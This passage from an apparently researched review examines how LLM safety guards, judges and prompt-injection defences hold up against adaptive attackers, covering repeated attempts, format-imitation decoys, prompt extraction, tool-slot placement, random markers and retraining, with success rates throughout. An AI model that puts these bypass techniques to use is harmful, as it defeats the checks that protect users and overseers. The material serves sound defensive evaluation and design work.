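Against the two-layer defence, letting attackers try ten times with the replies hidden added 30 successes, and showing them the replies added another 7. Those 7 could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether reading the replies helped.

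If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time, well above the 41% that Bayoumi and colleagues found. The actual rate is lower because some requests succeed within a few attempts, while others keep failing however the attacker rewords them. An operator therefore can't predict how a defence will do against a persistent attacker from its score on single attempts.

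A fixed test can also hide large differences between defences. In fixed tests on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against a safety reminder and 7.0% against a method that marks the user's text as data. With ten attempts, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%. Someone choosing from the fixed results would have had no reason to prefer the reminder, although attacks with ten attempts succeeded against it about half as often.

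### Guards reported to hold up

Two papers from 2026 report that new guards withstood adaptive attacks. Inventors of image-classifier defences made similar claims that stronger attacks later overturned, so the strength of each test matters as much as its result.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that compares each message with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, then checks the chatbot's answer. The paper assumes a "powerful and unconstrained adversary" but tests the guard against a much weaker one.

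In one test, jailbreak prompts contained five standard kinds of injected instruction meant to make the guard answer "uncertain", and the guard still detected 86% to 93% of these prompts. In another, a language model reworded 1,440 jailbreaks for up to 20 rounds to make them look less like known ones. About 16% became different enough to get past the comparison with known jailbreaks, and only 1.4% went on to produce a jailbreak.

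The original prompts succeeded 4.9% of the time, more often than the reworded ones. The rewording targeted only one of the guard's checks and seems to have damaged many of the jailbreaks, so this test is weak evidence of how the guard would do against someone trying to get past all of its checks. The injected instructions in the other test did target this guard's answer, but they followed standard patterns.

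Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a stronger test in *SelfGrader*. Their guard, also called SelfGrader, has a language model rate how harmful a request is and, separately, how harmless it is, then combines the probabilities of the possible ratings into a single score. An automated search aimed at the guard's decision had a success rate of 0% against SelfGrader, 47.1% against Llama Guard and 29.2% against another guard, SelfDefend. SelfGrader also flagged only 1.9% of harmless prompts on average. QGuard, another guard in the comparison, blocked every attack in the main tests, but it also blocked nearly every harmless prompt.

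SelfGrader may still not hold up against a determined attacker. The search was an existing general method and may not have been very strong. It got 47.1% of its attempts past Llama Guard, while a collection of handwritten jailbreaks got 56.2% past the same guard. The two tests may have used different requests, but a strong adaptive attack should normally beat a fixed collection.

SelfGrader's performance also depends on the model doing the rating. With Llama-3-8B, it let through 1.3% of the handwritten jailbreaks. With the older Vicuna-13B and a coarser rating scale, it let through 55.2%, even though nobody had fitted those jailbreaks to it. The 0% result is encouraging for the guard that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it isn't good evidence that the method works with every model.

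### What "adaptive" combines

All of these studies go beyond running known attacks once, but they give the attacker very different advantages.

| Study | Knowledge of the defence | Attempts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, fitted attack | Complete | Thousands of candidate texts | The guard's exact score |
| Nasr and colleagues, search on detectors | Not tested separately | A large search | The detector's score and verdict |
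| Bayoumi and colleagues, replies visible | None at the start | Up to 10 | The chatbot's replies |
| *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, new prompts | None | 1 | None |

All four also used text that wasn't in the public collections. Results for different guards in different rows therefore can't be compared directly. The biggest drops come from attackers who had several advantages at once, so they don't show how much an attacker gains from knowing the guard's categories, output format or threshold.

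Of these studies, Nasr and colleagues' test of a defence that relies on a secret comes closest to isolating the effect of an attacker's knowledge. Their search broke the defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information. But this defence detects attacks by running the agent twice, so the 19-point gain may not apply to an ordinary guard.

### An experiment that varies one thing at a time

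Researchers could separate these advantages by giving several groups of attackers the same harmful requests, all of which the guard flags when they are sent unmodified. The groups would need to be equally skilled, which researchers could arrange by assigning people at random or by using copies of the same language model.

| Group | Text | Attempts | Sees verdicts | Knows the guard's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
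| Known attacks | Public | 1 | No | No |
| New attacks | New | 1 | No | No |
| More attempts | New | 10 | No | No |
| Feedback | New | 10 | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | New | 10 | No | Yes |
| Feedback and knowledge | New | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of novelty, if reviewers had matched the public and new texts for how openly they state a harmful purpose. The third group would show what extra attempts add. The next two would show what feedback and knowledge each add when the number of attempts stays the same.

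The last group, which has both feedback and knowledge, is necessary because the two may work better together. Suppose the bypass rate is 40% with ten attempts alone, 45% with feedback, 42% with knowledge and 65% with both. Knowledge then adds only 2 points for an attacker who can't see the verdicts, but 20 points for one who can. Without the last group, researchers would wrongly conclude that knowledge hardly matters.

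Researchers could measure separately how much it helps attackers to know a guard's categories, output format or thresholds by splitting the informed attackers into three groups and telling each group only one of these facts. Attackers told none of these facts should get an equally long briefing about something irrelevant. Otherwise, the informed attackers might do better just because a longer briefing prompted more ideas.

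The experiment would also need checks on the attack and the guard:

- **An easier target.** Researchers should run the same attacks on a guard with known weaknesses. If the attacks fail there too, their failure against the new guard means little.
- **Results by attempt.** If the bypass rate is still rising at the tenth attempt, the final figure understates what a more patient attacker could achieve.
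- **Harmless messages.** The false-positive rate should come from the same guard at the same threshold, so that a guard can't do well by blocking everything.
- **Repeated runs.** When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their adaptive attack with a different random seed, the totals stayed the same, but about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome.

If each group received different requests, researchers would need about 385 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 50%. They would need almost 800 per group for the same chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 41% and 48% in the hidden-reply test. Giving every group the same requests would usually reduce these numbers.

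This is practical for small open models. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request to make up to ten attempts on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, running 385 requests for each of the four groups with ten attempts would take about 100 hours in total.

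## Does keeping the design secret help?

Keeping a guard's design secret can slow attackers down, but published tests give operators little reason to depend on it. In one test, hiding the guard's exact question made no difference. In another, attackers usually broke a defence without knowing how it worked. A random secret that changes with every request can work much better against attacks that need the secret, but many attacks work without it.

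### The case for secrecy as one layer

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers can keep a design secret as long as they don't depend on its secrecy. Hall and colleagues note that companies sometimes use publicly tested cryptography inside products whose broader designs they keep secret. A guard's operator could similarly test the guard as if attackers knew everything about it, then publish only what users need.

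Keeping a guard's categories and output format secret forces attackers to spend time, messages and money finding them out. It may also make it harder for attackers to reuse each other's work. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found that weaknesses discovered in one open-weight typed judge carried over fully to a close relative, but only partly or not at all to other models. An attacker who doesn't know which guard a company uses may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

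The largest benefit of secrecy may be that it delays the spread of attacks fitted to the guard. Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful messages a day, and its guard misses 5% of ordinary harmful messages and 60% of those that use a fitted attack. If 1% of senders use the attack, about 56 harmful messages pass each day. If someone shares it and half of the senders use it, 325 pass. Each month of delay would keep out about 8,100 harmful messages, mostly from casual users who could not have worked out the attack themselves.

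This assumes that secrecy causes the delay. An attacker who finds a weakness by trial and error can share it just as quickly whether or not the design is public.

### The case against

In the same example, the number of harmful messages that pass could rise almost sixfold overnight. An operator that had relied on secrecy and never tested the guard against an informed attacker would probably have no fix ready. Hall and colleagues call relying on obscurity "risky at best" and warn that it can create a false sense of security.

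Secrecy also keeps out people who would report flaws instead of exploiting them. Software companies now pay outsiders to find bugs, and the US standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through competitions that require a full public description of every entry. Hall and colleagues write that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage this kind of testing. Those terms mostly deter well-meaning testers, since criminals can ignore them.

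Publicly demonstrated attacks can change practices when warnings have not. Companies and governments used to publish "anonymised" data about people, despite early doubts about whether it was anonymous. They changed this practice after researchers identified individuals in data from sources such as Netflix and AOL.

However, openness doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes a flaw. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who noted that open code improves security only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. Because the weights were public, Kanwat could measure a serious weakness in five guards and retrain one, but the vendors had not responded when the paper came out.

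### Hiding the question and hiding the defence

In one test on Shieldstral, Kanwat varied how closely the attacker's imitation matched the developer's yes-or-no question. All flagged requests got through when the attacker used a paraphrase or a variant on the same topic, 89% did with a generic safety question, and 9% did with an unrelated question. An attacker who had only guesses, all of them wrong, also got 100% through.

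Hiding the exact wording therefore didn't protect Shieldstral. But this was an exploratory test on one guard, and the attackers still knew its format. Attackers can also easily guess that a safety guard checks for unsafe content. A guard that enforces an unusual rule, such as one against soliciting donations, might be harder to imitate without knowing the rule, but Kanwat didn't test one.

Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence with a less obvious secret. It protects AI agents from instructions planted in the material they read. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarise the material. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the action probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

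Nasr and colleagues' automated search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% with full knowledge. Secrecy made a real difference, but even with it, MELON stopped fewer than one attack in four.

The informed attacker knew MELON's whole paper and code, so the result doesn't show how much the hidden request alone helped. The comparison also comes from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B.

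Nasr and colleagues broke Data Sentinel, another defence that relies on a secret, in every case. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under review, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the word. The attacks didn't depend on learning the word.

These results suggest that secrecy helps more when the hidden part is hard to guess. Most people could guess roughly what a safety guard checks for, but few would guess that a defence runs the agent a second time with a different request. This is only a plausible explanation, because there is just one experiment of each kind.

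### When a hidden rule causes more mistakes

A hidden rule can also lead to more errors without any leak. Researchers have studied this in decisions such as lending, where applicants change what they can about themselves to get a better result. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as:

price of opacity = error rate with a hidden rule − error rate with a published rule

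Both rules are designed to withstand gaming. Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which keeping the rule secret always increases classification error, and recommend publishing the rule when that condition holds.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a series of applicants who know only the rules used in the past. An applicant who cannot qualify has no reason to change anything when the current rule is public, but may make pointless changes based on an old rule when it's hidden. The decision-maker then sees only the altered profile and so learns less from each mistake.

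In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in some settings and by k in others. Here γ, between 0 and 1, describes how well applicants remember older rules, and k is the largest number of different profiles that applicants could alter to look the same. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

The result from Shao and colleagues applies better to a guard's honest users than to its attackers. Someone who doesn't know the policy might reword an innocent medical question in a way that makes it look more suspicious. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to guards, though, because Shao and colleagues assume that the decision-maker learns the right answer after every decision and that some rule would classify everyone correctly, neither of which is usually true for a guard.

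### Can a random marker serve as a key?

Of the secrets a guard can have, a random marker around the untrusted text, like ByteChef's fence, comes closest to a key.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defence that picks its markers at random from a pool of 84. The pool is public, so an attacker has a 1 in 84 chance of guessing the marker on any one request, but about a 70% chance of being right at least once in 100 requests.

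In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the pool with a new pair of markers for every request. Each marker has 24 characters with 16 possible values each, so there are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible markers, about 200 times the number of keys for a simple substitution cipher.

The model still revealed its markers every time an attack told it to repeat them. But under the new design a leaked marker had already expired, whereas one from the pool could be useful again.

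Dorzhiev and Liu's main result is harder to interpret. On Llama-3.3-70B, the success rate of one attack fell from 88% with the pool to 38% with new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fell from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the improvement on Llama, because the attack used the same text every time and no markers leaked during these runs. The new markers also looked different from the old ones, and *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* had found that long, clearly labelled markers worked best.

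*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a cleaner test. The defence it tests adds a random six-character code to the names of items in the data an agent reads. If the characters are lowercase letters and digits, as in the paper's example, there are about 2.2 billion possible codes. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against attackers who had the right code and attackers who didn't.

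| Data | Attack success with no codes | With codes, attacker lacks the right one | With codes, attacker has the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 33–100% | 0% | 60–100% |
| JSON records | 31–43% | 0–3% | 0–3% |

On web pages, attacks always failed without the right code and usually succeeded with it. If the code leaks, the defence can be worse than none. For four of the six models, attackers with the right code did better than those facing no defence, perhaps because the code made false data look more genuine.

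On JSON records, whether the attacker knew the code made almost no difference, so secrecy can't explain the protection. The defence also told the models to trust only fields with the right code, which may have made them more careful.

In a test of a complete agent, the codes reduced attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. The remaining attacks worked without a code because they didn't depend on any particular field name. A guard's random fence likewise doesn't stop attacks that don't require the attacker to know it.

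Some markers may not need to be secret. *LTBD* (2026) reports that its learned markers held up against an attacker who knew them completely, although its training included the same kinds of forgery as were used in the test.

### Changing the prompt or the threshold

An operator could also keep the guard's prompt secret and reword it regularly, but chatbots leak their prompts easily. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal every secret in their prompts. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds. Ordinary code that checked the replies before sending them was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

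A guard that returns only a label or a number can't recite its prompt to an attacker, as a chatbot might, but its decisions still reveal the prompt's substance. Yao and colleagues made copies of commercial guardrails for under $85, and the copies reached a rule-matching rate above 0.92.

If an operator rewrote its policy every week and an attacker paid $85 to copy it each time, the attacker would spend about $4,400 a year. That might discourage a casual attacker but not a well-funded one, and the operator would have to retest the guard 52 times a year. In Kanwat's test, attackers didn't need the exact question, so rewording the policy would have achieved little.

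A fixed secret threshold has too few possible values to be a good key, and choosing the threshold at random for each request lets attackers resend a borderline message until it passes. In the earlier example of one million messages, 100 of them harmful, suppose the software chose the higher or lower threshold with equal probability for each request. On average, it would flag 85 harmful messages and about 5,500 harmless ones. But ten of the harmful messages score between the two thresholds, and each has a 50% chance of passing every time someone sends it. Someone who sends one of them five times has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once.

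*ADS-C* (2026), which is about preventing people from copying a classifier by querying it, describes the general problem as "Any defense that randomizes per query is invertible by repetition". *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in a randomised defence for image classifiers. ADS-C avoids it by always giving the same answer to the same input. A guard could do this too, but a harmless message that it wrongly blocked would then be blocked every time, and a reworded message could still get a different threshold.

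| Secret | Possible values | Can an attacker learn it from answers? | How fast can the operator replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New marker for each request | About 8 × 10²⁸ | Sometimes, but it has expired by then | Every request |
| Marker from a public pool | 84 | Sometimes, and it may be used again | Every request, but from the same pool |
| Wording of the policy | Very many, but with similar meanings | The meaning, approximately | In minutes, plus time for testing |
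| Fixed threshold | About 100 | Yes, approximately | Immediately, but error rates change |
| Random threshold | About 100 | The attacker can just try again | Every request |

Only the new marker comes close to a cryptographic key, and it protects only the boundary around the content.

An operator might instead hide a second guard and replace it from time to time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends running a second classifier that the attacker hasn't prepared for and watching for disagreements with the first. But it says that regularly changing the second classifier to limit what attackers learn is still untested.

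### What an operator could publish

Arguments about "openness" often treat very different kinds of information as one. An operator can publish any of these without the others:

| Information | Who it helps | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Users who want to follow the rules | The categories, many of them easy to guess |
| Threshold | Developers and outside auditors | A target, but not the score of any message |
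| Weights | Researchers who test and repair guards | Unlimited private practice, with scores |
| Test results | Anyone choosing a guard | A guide to where the guard is weak |

The case for publishing the policy is strong, because people can't follow rules they don't know. In the small test by Li and colleagues, knowing the threshold didn't noticeably help the search, so publishing it probably matters less than either side might expect.

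Weights are different because an operator can replace a threshold but can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

An operator can publish how often texts got past the guard model in testing without publishing the texts themselves. A bypass rate of 30% is useful to buyers and of little use to attackers, who could reuse the actual texts if they were published. Security researchers handle a similar problem through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. If the operator never released the texts, outsiders would find it hard to check the rate.

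Hall and colleagues think AI raises one problem that has no good parallel in security. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If people know exactly what a system measures, they can aim for a good score, which makes the score less useful. A cipher doesn't become less secure just because people know how it works. But Hall and colleagues also see benefits in publishing what a system measures, because outsiders need that information to check the system for bias.

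### The dispute over OpenAI's open guards

In late October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, both with public weights. In *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) asked experts whether the release would do more harm than good.

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said that releasing a guard model publicly would help attackers as well as defenders and make it easier to find ways past such guards. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "some kind of short-term pain" but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway, so developers should be given a free tool against less determined ones.

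Later tests partly support both sides. Kanwat got most flagged items past gpt-oss-safeguard through a paid service that returned only verdicts. The attack didn't need the weights, so keeping them private wouldn't have prevented it if OpenAI had sold access to the same guard.

Krueger's concern applies to attacks that use a guard's exact scores. The fitted attack by Lee and colleagues, which reduced Llama Guard 3's detection rate to 2%, used these scores. Anyone with the model's weights can compute them. Trager's argument is weaker if experts share their attacks with casual users.

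### What European rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* requires services that carry or host users' content to describe their moderation policies and tools in their terms and conditions, including any use of algorithmic decision-making (reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The Act clearly applies to a platform like Roblox's, but less clearly to a company's own chatbot.

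Under Article 15, all but the smallest companies must also publish regular reports that indicate how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The law therefore requires them to disclose the policy and some test results, but neither article mentions thresholds or model weights.

The largest platforms must also publish risk assessments and audit reports. Article 42 lets them remove information that could cause significant security vulnerabilities, but they must give regulators the complete reports and explain what they removed.

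Developers of general-purpose AI models come under a separate law, the AI Act, and can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code must give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and to companies building on their models within 14 days. The code recommends publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

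The European Commission explains that the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out details if publishing them would make their safeguards less effective, which could include a guard's threshold or known weaknesses. A small model that only classifies text probably isn't a general-purpose model, so the code would mainly affect guards that protect general-purpose models.

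## Which design changes protect a guard whose format is public?

Retraining has worked best against format imitation, in which the content resembles the guard's own task. Kanwat cut Shieldstral's bypass rate from 75% to about 1% by retraining it, while warnings, filters and special markers left the rate at 23% or more. But a search with access to the retrained guard's scores still got past it nearly every time. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, has reported good results against human attackers with a different design. It evaluates the chatbot's answer together with the question and combines two checks that make different mistakes.

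### Warnings and filters

The easiest change is to warn the guard about tricks in the content, but that did nothing against Kanwat's decoys. Warnings can work against persuasion, though not reliably. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested them on seven language models acting as judges. In one task, the judge marked answers to school maths problems, and an automated attacker searched for texts that contained no solution but would still be marked correct. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, these texts succeeded 43% of the time without a warning and 2% with one. But across all the models, tasks and layouts, the warning clearly helped in only 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3. An operator would have to test a warning on its own guard to know whether it helps.

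Software can also clean up the content before the guard reads it. Kanwat predicted that this would fix the problem, but the bypass rate was still 88% after altering the brackets in the content, 91% after deleting anything that looked like a label, and 93% with a random fence similar to ByteChef's. Shieldstral can apparently recognise a task without the exact characters that normally mark one.

A stricter filter blocks any content that resembles the guard's format. Kanwat's version stopped every imitation of the kinds on its list, but 23% of new kinds got through, nearly all because their labels weren't listed. A longer list would have caught those, so the 23% mostly measures how well the list's writer predicted what attackers would use.

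The filter's false alarms are a bigger problem. Harmless text such as forms, chat logs and JSON records often contains labels. On 500 harmless texts of this kind, Shieldstral flagged 5.8% on its own and 58.6% with the filter. The filter might be acceptable for a product that only receives short spoken questions, but not for a coding assistant.

### A separate slot for untrusted text

Most companies that sell access to language models let developers send text in several roles. The system role carries the developer's instructions, the user role carries the user's message, and the tool role carries results from tools such as a web search. OpenAI's published rules for its models gave tool results "no authority" at the time of Gros and Gleave's study. A developer might therefore put untrusted text in the tool role by formatting it as the result of a tool call that the model never made.

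Gros and Gleave expected the tool slot to make judges harder to fool. They ran the same automated search against each layout, using three attacker models and six runs per model, then tested the best text from each run on 60 new items. The tool slot made attacks clearly more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly less successful in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

Maths marking had the clearest results. The figures are the average share of questions on which the judge accepted a text with no solution.

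| Judge | Untrusted text in the user's message | Same, with a warning | Tool slot | Tool slot, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |

The warning that worked so well for GPT-5.4 stopped working once the text was in the tool slot. Gros and Gleave suspect that training causes this, because in most training examples a search result or a program's output is more reliable than what the user says. Models may therefore learn to believe tool results even if they also learn not to follow orders in them. Many of the successful texts claimed that an earlier check had already approved the answer, which is a factual claim rather than an order.

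These were general-purpose models with little or no reasoning before the verdict. When Gros and Gleave replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with more reasoning, the success rate in the tool slot fell to 27%. They didn't search for new attacks against the reasoning version, so 27% may be too low. Still, the result fits Kanwat's finding that imitations worked against gpt-oss-safeguard even though it keeps its policy in a separate role. A role marks where a text came from, but the model may misjudge how far to believe it.

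### Markers that no text can produce

A random fence is made of ordinary characters, so it only works while the attacker doesn't know them. Boundary tokens don't depend on secrecy. Before a language model reads a text, software converts it into numbered tokens, and some numbers are reserved so that no text ever converts into them. Kanwat's software converted the content separately, then placed one reserved token before it and another after it. An attacker who knew everything about this scheme still couldn't write either token, so it meets Kerckhoffs's requirement without a key.

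Adding the tokens alone also didn't lower the bypass rate, which was 75.0% without them and 76.8% with them. Shieldstral hadn't been trained on these tokens, so it hadn't learned to treat them as the edges of the content. Kanwat had predicted this and added the tokens mainly to see whether a guard could learn to use them.

### Training on the most harmful part

Kanwat then trained Shieldstral to give a text at least as high a score as its most harmful part would get alone. The original guard acts as the teacher. It scores the whole text and each part separately, and the highest of these scores becomes the target that the new guard learns to produce:

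target = max(f(whole text), f(part 1), f(part 2), …)

Here f is the original guard's score. In an attacked training example, the parts are the original request and the decoy. These invented scores show how the rule works:

| Training example | Whole text | Request alone | Decoy alone | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmless decoy | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Harmless request, harmful decoy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
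| Harmful only in combination | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Both harmless | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the original guard mostly scores the decoy and gives the whole text 0.02. The target of 0.95 trains the new guard not to do that. The formula includes the whole text because two parts can be harmless separately but harmful together, as in the third row. The last row trains the guard not to flag a text just because it contains an imitation, if nothing in it is harmful.

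Kanwat's training set had 16,250 examples. It contained 5,000 harmful or harmless items, each included once in its original form and twice with additions, nearly all of which were imitations, plus 1,250 harmless texts with labels in them. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

| Version of Shieldstral | Bypass rate, new kinds of imitation | Harmless structured text flagged |
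|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| With boundary tokens only | 76.8% | 6.8% |
| With the pattern filter | 23.2% | 58.6% |
| Retrained (two runs) | 0.8% and 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Retrained, with boundary tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Kanwat measured the bypass rates on kinds of imitation, decoy and question that had been kept out of training, so the guard hadn't just memorised them. Kanwat designed this test after seeing a first round of results, but bypass rates were low in that round too.

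An operator could apply the same formula without any training, by splitting each message into parts and taking the highest score. Kanwat tried this too, and 23.4% of the new imitations got through. To find the parts, the software used the same list of labels as the filter. During training, Kanwat already knew where the parts were, having written the attacks, and the finished guard reads the whole message without splitting it.

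Taking the maximum also keeps the guard from learning to ignore harmful decoys. Kanwat trained another version to give an attacked text the original request's score, whatever the decoy said. It resisted imitations about as well, with a bypass rate of 2.1%, but it learned to ignore decoys, so it flagged only 0.8% of texts that combined a harmless request with a harmful decoy. The version trained with the maximum flagged at least 95% of them. The Shieldstral retrained on correct labels flagged only about 8%, though it had become much better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Kanwat didn't test a version that combined correct labels with the maximum, which might have had both advantages.

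Because the original guard is the teacher, the retrained one tends to miss the same harmful items even when nobody is attacking. It flags about 46% of harmful items in that case, compared with 47% for the original. By the formula d × (1 − b), the original guard would stop about 12% of all harmful items under these imitations, and the retrained one about 46%. That is a large improvement, but more than half of the harmful items would still pass.

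The same training also worked on a small version of Llama Guard 3, where the bypass rate fell from 82% to 2.5%, but the side effect was worse. Among harmless texts that contained a harmless imitation, the share the guard flagged rose from 2.4% to 22.5%, and Kanwat doesn't know why. Few ordinary users would write such a text, but developers might if they paste a guard's prompt into a chatbot to ask about it.

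### A search that sees the score

All those imitations came from a fixed set. The score-guided search described earlier got 47 of 50 harmful items past the retrained guard and 34 past the version with boundary tokens added. This is the only result in which the tokens clearly helped, and it comes from one training run of each version.

In 34 of the 47 successes, the search used an arrangement that appeared in fewer than 2% of the attacked training examples. More varied training might therefore make the guard less vulnerable. But even perfect protection against format imitation would leave a weakness, because for 26 of the 47 items, the same search also succeeded with ordinary harmless text and no imitation.

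The search relied on the guard's scores, but in the version that used only harmless text, it chose the first text to try on each item before seeing any score. These first attempts got 28% of items past the original guard and 6% past the retrained one, so retraining seems to help a good deal against someone who can't see scores. However, anyone can download Kanwat's retrained guard and compute its scores themselves, and a separate method that used the guard's weights directly got past it on all 20 items tested. Kanwat advises operators to retrain the guard but "never act on its verdict alone".

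### Getting the verdict out

A guard model that writes its verdict as free text may also leave the verdict out, put it in a form the software can't read, or reach its output limit before giving it. Fixed-format decoding prevents most of these failures by limiting what the model can write at each step, so that the answer always fits a set form, such as a JSON record with one verdict field.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how often software could read Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts when the model compared pairs of chatbot answers. The software couldn't read about 24% of the free-text verdicts, but it could read almost all of those in a fixed format. The model's settings allowed it very little reasoning, and Ayyagari thinks a normal allowance would probably have avoided most of the failures. But an operator who wanted a fast, cheap guard might choose similar settings. If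 a guard's verdicts were unreadable for 24% of messages, software that blocked those messages would block about a quarter of harmless ones, while software that allowed them would let through about a quarter of harmful ones.

A fixed format can also prevent the software from reading the wrong verdict. In one of Gros and Gleave's tasks, the standard software took the first score in the judge's reply. If the judge quoted a high score from the attacker's text and then gave a low one of its own, the software recorded the high one. Taking the last score instead greatly reduced the number of successful attacks. The choice between first and last also mattered when gpt-oss-safeguard returned several verdicts at once.

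None of these changes improves the guard's judgement. A guard that judges a decoy instead of the real content will still put the wrong verdict in a valid record. Even with a fixed format, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same pair of answers gave different verdicts about 5% of the time on one benchmark. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.13%, so consistency depends heavily on the model.

Reading probabilities has the same limit. The software no longer needs to interpret text, but the probabilities still come from a model that has read the attacker's text. Imitations and false records could therefore still fool Shieldstral and Jev, which both return probabilities.

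Probabilities let an operator see attacks that nearly worked. Li and colleagues asked their judges whether an assistant should continue with the user's task or take an action an attacker had requested. Every judge chose the attacker's action at most 1% of the time, so the judges looked alike from their verdicts alone. But the attacker's text raised the average probability of that action by 6.4 percentage points for Jev and by 1.5 points or less for the other judges.

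### Simple rules can make the same mistake

If language models are easy to mislead, an operator might prefer ordinary code with fixed rules. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) compared the two in tools that check websites for security holes by sending a test attack and reading the site's response to decide whether it worked. They asked how easily someone who controls part of the response could make the tool report a hole that isn't there.

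The rules were easier to fool than the models. One rule confirmed a vulnerability whenever the response contained certain words, and an attacker needed to control only about 2% of the response, or roughly six characters, to trigger it. For eight small open-weight models acting as judges, the median share an attacker needed to control was 50%, or about 157 characters. Another rule looked for exposed secrets, and a sentence saying that no secret had been exposed triggered two versions of it in 88% of cases.

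Fujiyama and Shamim compare this to prompt injection, in which a model fails to separate data from instructions. A rule that searches a response for certain words "does not separate data from *verdict*", because anyone who can write the words can produce the verdict.

A rule's safety depended on the evidence it used. Of the tool's 15 rules, attackers could fool the nine that relied on things an attacker could write and know in advance. The other six relied on evidence such as a secret value the tester had just generated or a message sent to the tester's own server. Fujiyama and Shamim used this distinction to predict the results for 16 more rules before attacking them. All 16 predictions were right, but the researchers had given the attacker an extra ability after one early miss. Under the original assumptions, 13 were right.

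One fix was to require either evidence the attacker couldn't write or two separate signs of a vulnerability before the tool confirmed a finding. This cut the success rate of attacks from 97% to 0%, but the tool then confirmed only 18% of 39 real findings, down from 100%, because each finding had produced just one sign. Adding a third verdict, "escalate", recovered the rest by sending them to a person. Attacks still produced no false confirmations, but 97% of the attacked cases now went to reviewers, so an attacker could use up the reviewers' time.

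These figures may not hold elsewhere. Most of the evidence came from a single application, and findings counted as real if they met the tool's own rules. The protection also fails if the attacker owns the tested site, because the site receives the tester's secret value.

This fix works only for questions that can be answered without relying on the attacker's text. For example, the company's own software can separately report whether an email passed its spam check, so a guard should never take that fact from the email. This rule would probably have stopped some of the forgeries that worked on Jev. The fix can't help a guard decide whether a request is harmful, because that depends on what the attacker wrote.

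Combining a rule with a judge can produce a check that is easier to fool than either alone. Fujiyama and Shamim tested a combination that confirmed a finding if either the rule or a panel of models did. Attackers fooled it 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the rule alone and 6% for the panel. A guard would make the same mistake if it passed a message whenever either of two checks passed it. If the software instead blocks a message whenever either check flags it, an attacker has to get past both, but users face the false alarms of both checks.

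### Anthropic's classifiers

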